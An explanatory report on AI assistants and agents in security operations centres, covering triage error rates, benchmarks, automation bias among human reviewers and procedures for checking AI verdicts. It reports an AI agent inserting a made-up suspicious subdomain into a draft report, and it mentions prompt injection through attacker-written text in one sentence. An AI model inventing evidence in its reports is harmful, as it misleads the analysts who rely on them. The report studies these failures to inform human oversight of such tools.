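# Checking AI recommendations and limiting AI data access in enterprise security teams

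## What do AI tools do in a security team, and what is there to constrain?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Detection software raises alerts around the clock, most of them about harmless events, and much of the team's work is finding the few that matter. AI tools now help with nearly everything a SOC does. Most of the newer ones are built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They are either assistants, which answer questions, summarise or recommend and leave the action to a person, or agents, which carry out several steps themselves, including calls to other systems.

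These tools make mistakes, and they must read a good deal of sensitive material to be useful. Security teams constrain them by checking what they recommend, auditing the data they can reach, and mapping how connected AI products pass data and authority to one another.

### One alert from start to finish

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes a real alert from the SOC of a large university, with the identifying details removed. On 6 July 2026, just after 14:00 UTC, a network sensor recorded a computer on the university's network opening an encrypted connection to an outside server. The server's name began with four common words joined by hyphens, the default pattern for Cloudflare's tunnel service, which lets people reach a private machine from the internet. Students use these tunnels for ordinary reasons, but at least one hacking group, Blue Alpha,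 uses them to control machines it has infected.

A detection rule matched the server's name in the sensor's log entry against the pattern and raised an alert. Many organisations run such rules in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and raises alerts from them. Teams can use an AI tool even this early, to score how unusual events are or to draft the rule.

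The next step is triage, the first judgement on whether the alert is a real threat and how urgent it is. An AI tool can read the alert and propose that judgement. Judging well requires investigation, which at this university meant a chain of look-ups. The analyst checked the outside address with services that track malicious ones, searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, matched that address to a device, and matched the device to its owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, but an agent can run the whole chain of look-ups.

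If the traffic looks hostile, the team moves to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating the computer or disabling its owner's account. An AI tool can recommend this step or, with the right permissions, take it. Finally, the analyst writes a report, or has an AI tool draft it, and files it with the ticket. If the report describes the alert as harmless, the decision is called a closure, and normally nobody looks at the alert again.

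### Five kinds of output, two kinds of error

Along that chain an AI tool can produce five different things, and an error costs more in some than in others.

1. A verdict on the alert, such as "benign". A wrong one either wastes an analyst's time or buries an attack.
2. A summary of what happened. If it omits or invents a detail, a reader who never opens the logs has no way to notice.
3. A piece of code or a query, for instance a search over the logs. A faulty search can come back empty, and an empty result looks just like a clean one. One analyst at the university had to point out that a search had found nothing because it covered only one kind of log.
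4. A proposed action. This does no harm until somebody carries it out.
5. An action already taken. A reviewer can only reverse it, where reversal is possible at all.

Closing an alert counts as an action already taken when an agent does it by itself, even though it looks like only a verdict. It is easy to overlook because nothing visibly happens.

A tool's verdicts can be wrong in two ways. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them are real attacks. The tool flags 20 alerts as malicious, and 8 of those are real attacks. The other 12 are false positives, harmless events judged malicious. The 2 attacks that the tool judged harmless are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious, which is 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of malicious events that the tool flags, which is 8 of 10, or 80%.

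This tool got 986 of the 1,000 alerts right, but overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a tool that called every alert harmless would get 990 right and catch no attacks. Teams most need to know recall, which is harder to measure than precision. Someone reviews the 20 flagged alerts and finds the 12 false alarms as part of normal work, but nobody reopens the 980 closed alerts, which include the 2 missed attacks. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, a survey for the security training company SANS, found that 37% of respondents tracked precision and only 25% tracked recall.

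### What analysts use the tools for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a firm that monitors other companies' systems, sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The study gives a detailed record of early use, but the model is now several generations old. The largest share of queries, 31%, concerned computer commands; typically an analyst pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with wording, and 11% concerned code and scripts. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as "is this malicious?". Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves.

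That may be so, but the set-up would probably have produced a low number anyway. GPT-4 had no connection to the firm's internal systems or to the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. An analyst who asked whether an alert was malicious was asking a tool that could not look. (One enthusiast also typed about 600 of the queries, though the ranking of the main tasks held when the researchers left that person out.)

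The university study shows what changes when the AI tool can look things up itself. Two doctoral students worked in the SOC as analysts and built an agent called the Companion. It takes a ticket, runs the look-ups and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change anything in them. For the last four months of the fieldwork, the more experienced analysts could choose to use it, and the researchers compared its drafts on 108 tickets with the reports the analysts filed.

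Analysts reused the draft's text, whole or in part, on 91% of the tickets. They kept its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action it proposed and recommended none, mostly while keeping the rest of the draft. The tunnel alert above is typical of the cases where they disagreed with the draft. The Companion's drafts rated 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign, including 15 similar tunnel alerts. The analysts knew that it is normal for a student to set up a tunnel on a university network, but no database the tool could query contained that information.

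Nobody judged the tickets independently, so there are no established correct answers to compare the tool's output or the analysts' changes against. I would therefore be wary of reading the 67% as the tool's accuracy, or the changes as a sign that human checking works, though Banstola and colleagues read them roughly that way.

Analysts also lowered 34 of the 36 verdicts they changed and raised the other 2. The study's counts imply that they changed none of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but any false negatives would be among them, and the study had no way to find them.

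The analyst almost missed one error. The draft for another tunnel alert included a suspicious subdomain that appeared in neither the alert nor any look-up. It looked like every other indicator in the report, and the analyst discovered that it was made up only by asking where it had come from.

Analysts barely used the Companion until the researchers attached screenshots of the pages behind each look-up, which a text-only model could not have made up. In the last four weeks, analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through it, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The study is small, and three people supplied 100 of the 108 tickets and chose which ones. But it shows how quickly using a voluntary aid can become a habit.

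### How often the tools act without approval

Workload is the usual argument for letting AI tools do more. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. The median is much lower, at roughly 100 alerts a day, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for the vendor Prophet Security. At ten minutes each, that is work for about two people.

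Still, many teams do not keep up with their alerts. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were not investigated. For those alerts, the alternative to an AI verdict is no verdict, which is a real point in the tools' favour despite the vendor's interest in making it.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 practitioners use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use it outside one. Bromiley's survey had 536 respondents, all from organisations that use AI or plan to, and 39% named automated incident response as a use. Automated responses may still require human approval. When respondents described the maturity of their deployment, only 7% chose "fully autonomous", which the questionnaire defined as operating with very little oversight.

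Vendors' figures are higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll by the start-up Strike48 of 534 leaders, 74% of whom had deployed agents, up from 36% in May. In the poll, 30% let agents act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them first. Growth alone is unlikely to explain a doubling within months, and the sample or the wording may have changed.

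The SANS figures are more independent than the others, but SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors for the AI survey, including Google and Microsoft, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security. Letting AI tools act with little or no supervision looks like a minority practice, at 7% or 30% depending on who asks and how. Neither SANS report counts the alerts that AI tools close without human review, the figure most directly relevant to missed attacks.

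### Three practices and the failures behind them

The first failure is a wrong recommendation that somebody follows, and the defence is to check recommendations. In one case from the university study, a computer had contacted a harmless service that looks up a machine's public address, which data-stealing malware also uses. The alert linked to a page about one such piece of malware as background, and the Companion's draft wrongly reported that malware as present on the computer. The analyst closed the alert as benign, but a more trusting one might have isolated a healthy machine. A correct diagnosis can also come with a bad remedy. Priyesh Bansal, a product leader at the AI company Cerebras Systems, told SC Media that a change to a production system usually needs preparation with the engineers, or the fix may disrupt more than the original problem did. However, a check that takes as long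 as the investigation saves no time. People also tend to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking, which researchers call automation bias. A team therefore has to choose which outputs to check, and how.

Auditing data reach is meant to prevent a different failure, the exposure of data through the tool. Data reach is everything an AI tool can read, directly or through connected accounts, indexes and products. At eSentire, GPT-4 could read whatever an analyst pasted in. The Companion could search logs and look up records that tie a network address to a named person, so the researchers ran it on a machine inside the SOC to keep such details on the organisation's network. Bromiley points out that AI agents inherit the permissions of the users and service accounts behind them, so a tool may be able to fetch far more than its task requires. The remedy is least privilege,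 which means giving each account or tool only the access its task needs. This matters all the more because attackers write some of the text a security tool reads, and a model may follow instructions planted there (prompt injection).

Faults can also pass from one product to another through connectors, which are links such as plugins or access tokens that let an AI product read from or act on another system. At the university, the Companion's draft wrongly reported malware on a healthy computer, but the mistake went no further because the tool could change nothing and a person read the draft. If a second product had read such drafts and isolated every machine they listed as infected, a user would have lost the use of a healthy computer over a misread link, even though both products worked as designed. By mapping the connections, a team can find such a path before an error spreads along it.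 The map has to cover authority as well as data. Bansal warns that identity and the limits of a permission can get lost as a request moves between agents. He wants records that separate what a person did, what an agent did on a person's behalf, and what an agent did alone within limits approved in advance.

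## How often are AI security recommendations wrong, and in what ways?

In published tests from 2026, AI triage tools judged anywhere from about 3% to 70% of attack alerts harmless. One study found that whole range with the same model and alerts by changing only how the agent worked. An accuracy figure therefore means little without details of the test.

### Error rates in two benchmarks

Some of the best results come from an agent that investigates incidents in Amazon's cloud. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon Web Services and developed the agent, tested it on 794 cases in *SIR-Bench*.

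The cases began as 129 patterns from the company's internal incident records. For each pattern, the team's software built a matching setup in a test cloud account and carried out an attack there, which produced real logs. A language model then wrote variations, and security engineers reviewed them and threw out about 15%. The final set had 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, such as routine administrative work that resembles an attack.

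The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14 of 475. It rejected 73.4% of the false alarms and wrongly kept 85 of 319. Results differed by type of case:

| Type of case | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (password guessing) | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% |

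The agent did worst on false alarms about malicious files, failing to dismiss more than half of them. It could read only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services, which does not record what programs do inside a server. Without the evidence it needed to decide, the agent often raised an alarm. This is safer than dismissing a real threat, but someone has to deal with the false alarms.

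Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The rates by type imply that the agent wrongly kept about 100 false alarms and rejected 69%, which does not match the totals, although the count of missed attacks does match those rates. The paper also gives a higher share of attacks with five or more new findings (68.4%) than with three or more (64.6%), which is impossible.

Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced human analysts, who they say detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. These figures are estimates from operational data. Analysts did not work through the same 794 cases as the agent, so the comparison does not show that the agent detects more attacks than people do. Operational data is also a poor measure of how many attacks analysts miss, because few missed attacks are ever discovered.

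Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) got far worse results from ordinary agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They tested five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, the agent had to decide what to search for, then close the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

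The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The best design, which was also the simplest, read each alert, did at most three look-ups and then gave a verdict. Designs that used more computation, by voting over several investigations or reviewing their own answers, missed more attack alerts.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA that missed only 7 of 225 (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second agent challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than the ordinary designs did, and it can ask for another search.

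This is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives. AIDA did no better than this filter would have, although neither it nor the ordinary agents were told about the pattern. It also missed four of the five alerts from the rarer phases of the attack, though five is too few to estimate a miss rate. On a second set of recorded logs with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

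Most of AIDA's improvement probably comes from how its evidence-gathering agent searches and records what it finds, rather than from the debate between agents. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, that agent caught 92.6% of attacks when it decided alone, the same share as the full system. The other two agents seem mainly to have reduced false positives, from five to one, and that difference could be chance.

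### Models without evidence

Four language models working on their own correctly flagged none of the malicious cases in a study covered by Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (May 2026). The study, *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), found that the same models reached about 93% inside a structured workflow.

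The researchers took two half-hour logs from one web server, one from during an attack and one from a quiet period. They paired each with an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". In the simplest version, a model received this alert with summary counts from a network sensor and had to answer malicious, benign or uncertain.

In the workflow, the model first chose from a short list of prepared searches and could write one of its own. It also picked keywords for searching the text logs. Software ran the searches, a second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict or sent the case through the workflow once more. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model on each stretch of logs.

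During the attack, the workflow's verdicts were correct 100% of the time with GPT-5-mini, 95% with Qwen3, 94% with Claude 3 Haiku and 81% with Gemma 3. Without the workflow, the models never answered "malicious", as Help Net Security reported. The paper's text says they all judged the attack benign, but in its results GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, Claude 99 times and Qwen 65 times. Only Gemma always answered "benign", and it did so in the quiet period too.

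Without the workflow, the models saw only a vague alert and a few totals, so "uncertain" was a sensible answer. They did not see the log entries that the workflow retrieved, including 286 failed logins for one user. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model needs the logs, but weak evidence that models mistake attacks for harmless events.

The 93% is also an average over 400 runs on a single attack. It measures how consistently the models reached the right answer in one situation, and other attacks could give a very different figure. For the quiet period, the workflow wrongly answered "malicious" in only 2 of 400 runs, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" all 100 times, so an analyst would still have to look at each of those alerts.

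### What happens when attacks are rare

About 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench are attacks. In a working SOC the share is far smaller, and this changes what the same error rates mean. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are attacks. At SIR-Bench's rates:

- The agent flags about 97 of the 100 attacks and misses about 3.
- Of the 9,900 harmless alerts, it wrongly keeps about 2,630 and closes about 7,270.
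- Precision is 97 out of roughly 2,730 flagged alerts, or about 3.6%.
- The 3 missed attacks are among some 7,270 closures, or one in roughly 2,500.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of attacks.

| Share of alerts that are attacks | Precision of flagged alerts | Closures that hide an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (about the benchmark's mix) | 85% | 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 1 in 2,500 |
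| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1 in 25,000 |

Wrongly closing an alert usually does far more harm than wrongly flagging one, since it can leave an attacker inside the network. Wrongly closed alerts are also more tedious to find. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing the 2,730 flagged alerts takes about 455 hours and turns up an attack roughly every five hours, while reviewing the closed ones takes about 1,210 hours and turns up an attack every 400 hours. A reviewer of closed alerts would agree with the agent some 2,500 times for each mistake they found, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

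Checking a small random sample of closures is unlikely to find missed attacks, and it becomes less likely as the tool misses fewer of them. A sample of 100 closures would have about a 4% chance of including one of the three missed attacks. The best ordinary agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested would close about 40 of the 100 attacks, and a sample of the same size would have about a one-in-three chance of including one.

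This arithmetic assumes that an agent's error rates stay the same outside the benchmark, which may not hold. It also counts alerts, not attacks, and a single attack often sets off many alerts. All 225 attack alerts in the Tsegai study came from one campaign, so the team could still notice the intruder even if an agent missed several.

### How a verdict goes wrong

Many false positives occur because the tool lacks local knowledge. A nightly backup and a data theft can both copy a large amount of data to an outside server, and the only evidence that distinguishes them may be a backup schedule that the tool cannot read. Begimher and colleagues built many of their false alarms from legitimate activity of this kind, including access by partner companies and storage that its owners had made public on purpose. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting agents to records of account roles, approved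 maintenance and what each machine is for. That could help, but some local knowledge is not recorded, and each new connection lets the tool read more data.

A tool can also give more weight to an alert's label than to the evidence. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an example from an early trial of the university's Companion in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. An alert flagged a possible SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web request, and a function named REVERSE was used to hide it. The Companion found that the alert's signature matched and that VirusTotal, a service that collects malware reports, had detections for the outside address. It classified the alert as malicious and recommended isolating the machine.

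The analyst then asked the Companion to check the actual traffic. Someone had requested an ordinary image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", and the traffic contained no database command. The Companion changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The trial covered only eight tickets, so it cannot show how common this is, but it shows that an agent can have access to the evidence and still not use it properly.

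Faulty searches are more dangerous because they tend to result in closed alerts. One of the five designs in the Tsegai study, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and look-ups, as the Companion does. It closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attacks followed investigations that found no records.

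The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, which looked successful because most alerts were harmless anyway. When they found no records, they closed 937 alerts correctly and 211 wrongly, so 18% of those closures missed an attack. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so an alert with no records was no more likely to be harmless than any other.

Even AIDA made this mistake once in the second set of logs. An attacker was trying a long list of web addresses, but one agent searched for a single exact address from the list and found only the original alert. The other two agents worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert. A search for everything the attacker had requested might have revealed the pattern.

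In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied the use of AI to summarize security incidents, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could take less effort and be more readable and consistent.

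An omission matters even more when another AI step relies on the summary. In the Oslo workflow, the call that gives the verdict receives the summary but none of the underlying search results. If the summary leaves out the failed logins, that call cannot recover them.

### False assurances are harder to catch than false alarms

All these errors can happen without an attacker, and so can errors in the other tools that an AI tool consults. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested what happens when a language model receives wrong information from a program it is supposed to rely on.

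Their experiment concerned code review. A static analyser is a program that examines code without running it, and security teams often pass its findings to a language model for a final judgement. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and the version after its developers fixed it. They ran 16,572 audits on eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors. The experiment worked as follows:

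1. An analyser listed the risky operations in a function, such as reading from a position in memory. For each one it noted which safety checks came first and what might be missing.
2. The researchers gave a model the function with different sets of notes. Some audits had no notes and others had true ones.
3. For some vulnerable functions, they invented a false assurance that the missing check was there. One such note placed a check on line 12, which only contained an instruction to return −1.
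4. For some fixed functions, they invented a false alarm that the new check was missing.
5. The model judged each function vulnerable or safe, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those it gave when it had true notes about the same operations.

The models could have caught every false note by reading the function they were given, but false assurances still cut DeepSeek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points, with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 losing the most. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised the share of fixed functions that DeepSeek-chat judged safe from 67% to 79%.

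The models' written answers suggest why. A model usually looked for a check that a note wrongly described as missing, found it and rejected the note, but it often repeated a false claim that a check was present without investigating further. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

False assurances may be harder to disprove than false alarms, because the model has to establish that something is absent. Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek-chat directly to check each claim. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could catch most false assurances but usually did not check them unless asked. The results still partly support the idea that assurances are harder to disprove, because the model caught every false assurance in 36 of 57 functions and every false alarm in 48 of 57.

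False notes did not mislead every model. Kimi K2.6 labeled nearly everything vulnerable, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected in the main test but lost 11 points on a later set of functions. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the only fully tested configuration with it on was not misled, so newer systems that reason at length may do better.

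Even with correct notes, the models were not very good at telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. Correct notes raised overall accuracy by only about two points. Without notes, DeepSeek-chat found 45% of the vulnerable functions. DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning on, found 78% but cleared only 36% of the fixed ones. The test was hard because the two versions were nearly identical and the models could not see the rest of the program, but a model's verdict that code is safe is still weak evidence on its own.

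These findings may not apply directly to alert triage. A clean result from a reputation service is a form of assurance, and if agents accept such results without looking further, their errors will be alerts wrongly closed. But the Companion made the opposite mistake with the image file, accepting an alarm too readily. In the code experiment, the model already had everything it needed to test a claim, while an agent in a SOC may have to run another search. Agents may not show the same preference for checking alarms when doing so requires that extra step.

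### Checking the claims separately

Liu and Gao tried to make the model more careful by rewording each assurance as a claim that still needed verification. In the first test, accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. They concluded that they had overestimated the effect in the first test because they had used the same functions to choose the best of several wordings and to measure how well it worked.

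Moving the check into a separate step worked better. One call to the model compares each claim in the notes with the code and quotes the line that confirms or contradicts it. A second call receives the confirmed notes and a list of the contradicted claims, and does the audit. In development, listing the contradicted claims worked better than removing them.

Liu and Gao finalized this method before running it once on 300 new pairs. DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, and its accuracy on vulnerable functions with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The method also doubles the number of calls to the model.

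In the Tsegai study, asking an agent to reconsider its answers introduced more errors than it corrected. One design reviewed its own verdicts and changed 95, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Another wrote itself checking questions and changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132. In 74 of the first design's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new records and was only reinterpreting what it already had. The separate step in the code experiment, by contrast, compared specific claims with the code itself, which gave the model a firmer basis for correcting its judgement.

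## Do people catch the AI's mistakes when they check?

People catch some of an AI tool's mistakes, but they miss more attacks when the tool has told them that nothing is wrong. In a randomised trial, security analysts who saw an AI agent wrongly call a phishing email harmless missed the attack 46% of the time. Analysts who judged such emails without a verdict missed 17%. (A phishing email poses as a trusted sender, usually to steal a password or install malware.)

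### A trial with planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested the company's agent for sorting emails that staff report as suspicious. The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent classified all 93 correctly.

That left no mistakes for analysts to catch, so Bono created 15. Ten were false assurances, in which he changed the verdict on a real phishing email to "not malicious" and attached the agent's reasoning about a similar harmless email. For example, he paired an email impersonating Microsoft 365 with reasoning about a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The other five were false alarms.

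The 167 analysts came from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was right for 23 of them (4 malicious and 19 harmless). The other two were a planted false assurance and a planted false alarm. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasoning. The five emails with a "malicious" verdict came first. Bono told this group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.
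- The Blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts or reasoning, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Analysts who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. A correctly identified attack counted four times as much as a correctly identified harmless email.

| What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group (saw no verdict) |
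|---|---|---|
| Flagged an attack that the agent also flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Passed a harmless email that the agent also passed | 86% | 65% |
| Flagged a harmless email with a planted false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Missed an attack with a planted false assurance | 46% | 17% |

Analysts missed about half of the planted false alarms either way. The control group, which saw no verdicts, misjudged nearly as many of those emails, so the emails themselves were probably confusing. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts, and adds that the Aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails.

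The trial was too small to be sure of that. Judging from the group sizes, a false alarm could have done anything from lowering analysts' error rate by 13 percentage points to raising it by 25. A false assurance raised it by somewhere between roughly 12 and 46 points, which is clearly harmful, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and Gao found a similar contrast in language models, but the trial only weakly supports it in people.

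The agent's verdicts seem to have made analysts less suspicious without making them much worse at telling phishing from harmless emails. The control group flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails, and the Aware group flagged 14%. A statistic called d′ measures how well people tell two categories apart, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. For emails that the agent called harmless, d′ calculated from the trial's averages is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the Aware group.

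Checking less carefully is reasonable when a verdict is right 95% of the time. Across the whole queue, both groups caught about four in five attacks, and the Aware group raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The verdicts helped with most emails but hurt performance on the few that the agent had got wrong.

### Should the agent close what it judges harmless?

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts agree with "not malicious" verdicts so often that reviewing those emails takes time and adds little protection.

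If the Aware group in the trial had reviewed only the flagged emails, it would have found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Skipping the rest of the queue accounts for 83% of that gain. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of the emails in the queue are malicious. With the planted error rates and 20% malicious emails, it falls to 3.1.

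The argument about protection is weaker. Analysts who saw a false assurance still caught 54% of those attacks, all of which the agent would have closed. At the trial's rates, Aware analysts who read the whole queue would catch about 81% of attacks, while those who read only the flagged emails would catch 70%. Bono notes that 70% is not significantly different from the control group's 79%, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference.

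The control group did even better on the planted false assurances, catching 83% of those attacks. This supports blind checks, in which a person judges a case without seeing the AI's verdict. However, the control group also flagged many harmless emails. A team that compared blind judgements with the agent's verdicts would have to settle about nine disagreements in every 25 emails. Five times out of six, those disagreements would include the attack that the agent missed. Whether this is worth the time depends on how many closures the team has to review.

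The trial has other limits besides Microsoft testing its own product:

- Each analyst saw only one false assurance, so the 46% represents 26 of 56 people.
- The Aware group always saw the false assurance among the last 20 emails, while the control group could see it anywhere. Tiredness may explain part of the difference. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group, so its results could separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order, but Bono does not report how many of these attacks it missed.
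- The analysts did not know which senders and newsletters were normal at Microsoft, which may be why the control group flagged so many harmless emails.
- The published times are labelled as seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes. At 2.8 minutes for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one, 25 emails take about 50 minutes, which matches the reported total of 50.5.

Fifty minutes with an unfamiliar tool also cannot show what happens after months of mostly correct verdicts.

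### Why reviewers go along with the tool

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They asked each person to rate five risks of using language models: invented facts, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because participants feared it would let an attack through.

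Participants named seven human causes:

- Analysts with less expertise trust the tool more.
- Constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- People gradually drift into accepting whatever the tool produces.
- Time pressure makes its answer a tempting shortcut.
- Tired or burnt-out analysts have less energy to question it.
- A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
- People feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI.

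One SOC manager said that when a tool works well, people skip a review because it is easier, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output themselves.

These are opinions, and the researchers chose the five risks. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and probably more interested in language models than the average practitioner. Experiments in other fields support some of the causes the participants named, though not always in the way they described.

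The clearest evidence on whether expertise helps people catch AI mistakes comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and less sharply, from 82% to 46%, among very experienced ones.

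Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their overall performance, but in 7% of assessments they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

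People may also check more reliable tools less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

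Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while all four others used experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is a good reason not to apply results from online participants to a SOC. But the radiologists and Bono's analysts were professionals doing familiar kinds of work, and they still followed wrong advice.

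There is still little direct evidence from security. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Rheault and colleagues (2026) call human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of such systems. The only directly relevant result they found was that ten expert reviewers judged fake threat reports to be genuine as often as they did real ones.

### A checking procedure on one alert

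Suppose a file server starts sending 38 GB to an outside address at 02:10, using the backup software's account. An AI assistant calls the transfer benign, saying that the nightly backup starts at 02:00 and that a search found nothing else unusual from the account. An analyst could check this verdict in five steps.

1. Judge first. The ticket hides the assistant's verdict until the analyst has entered one. After reading the alert, the analyst writes: "Uncertain. Harmless if this is the backup going to our usual provider." The queue should not be sorted by the assistant's suspicion either, because the order would give its verdict away.
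2. Open the raw evidence. The analyst now sees the verdict and reads the firewall's log entries as well as the assistant's summary. The summary says the data went to "cloud storage", but the address belongs to a hosting company that the organisation does not use.
3. Rerun the query. The analyst checks which logs and hours the assistant searched, and finds that it looked only at the file server's logs from 02:00 to 03:00. A search of all sign-in logs for the past 24 hours shows that someone used the backup account from an unfamiliar computer at 23:40. If a search returns nothing, the analyst tests it on an event that should be there, such as the previous night's backup.
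4. Look for the fact that would refute the verdict. If this was the backup, the backup system should have a record of sending 38 GB to that address. The record instead shows a 6 GB job to the usual provider, which finished at 02:05. The analyst escalates the alert.
5. Record the reason. The analyst writes: "Not the backup. Backup system shows 6 GB to a different address, and the account signed in from an unknown computer at 23:40." The ticket also keeps the analyst's first judgement and the assistant's verdict, so the team can count how often each was right.

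In this example, the fourth step alone would have exposed the mistake. It is also the easiest step to skip, because the assistant's explanation already sounds complete.

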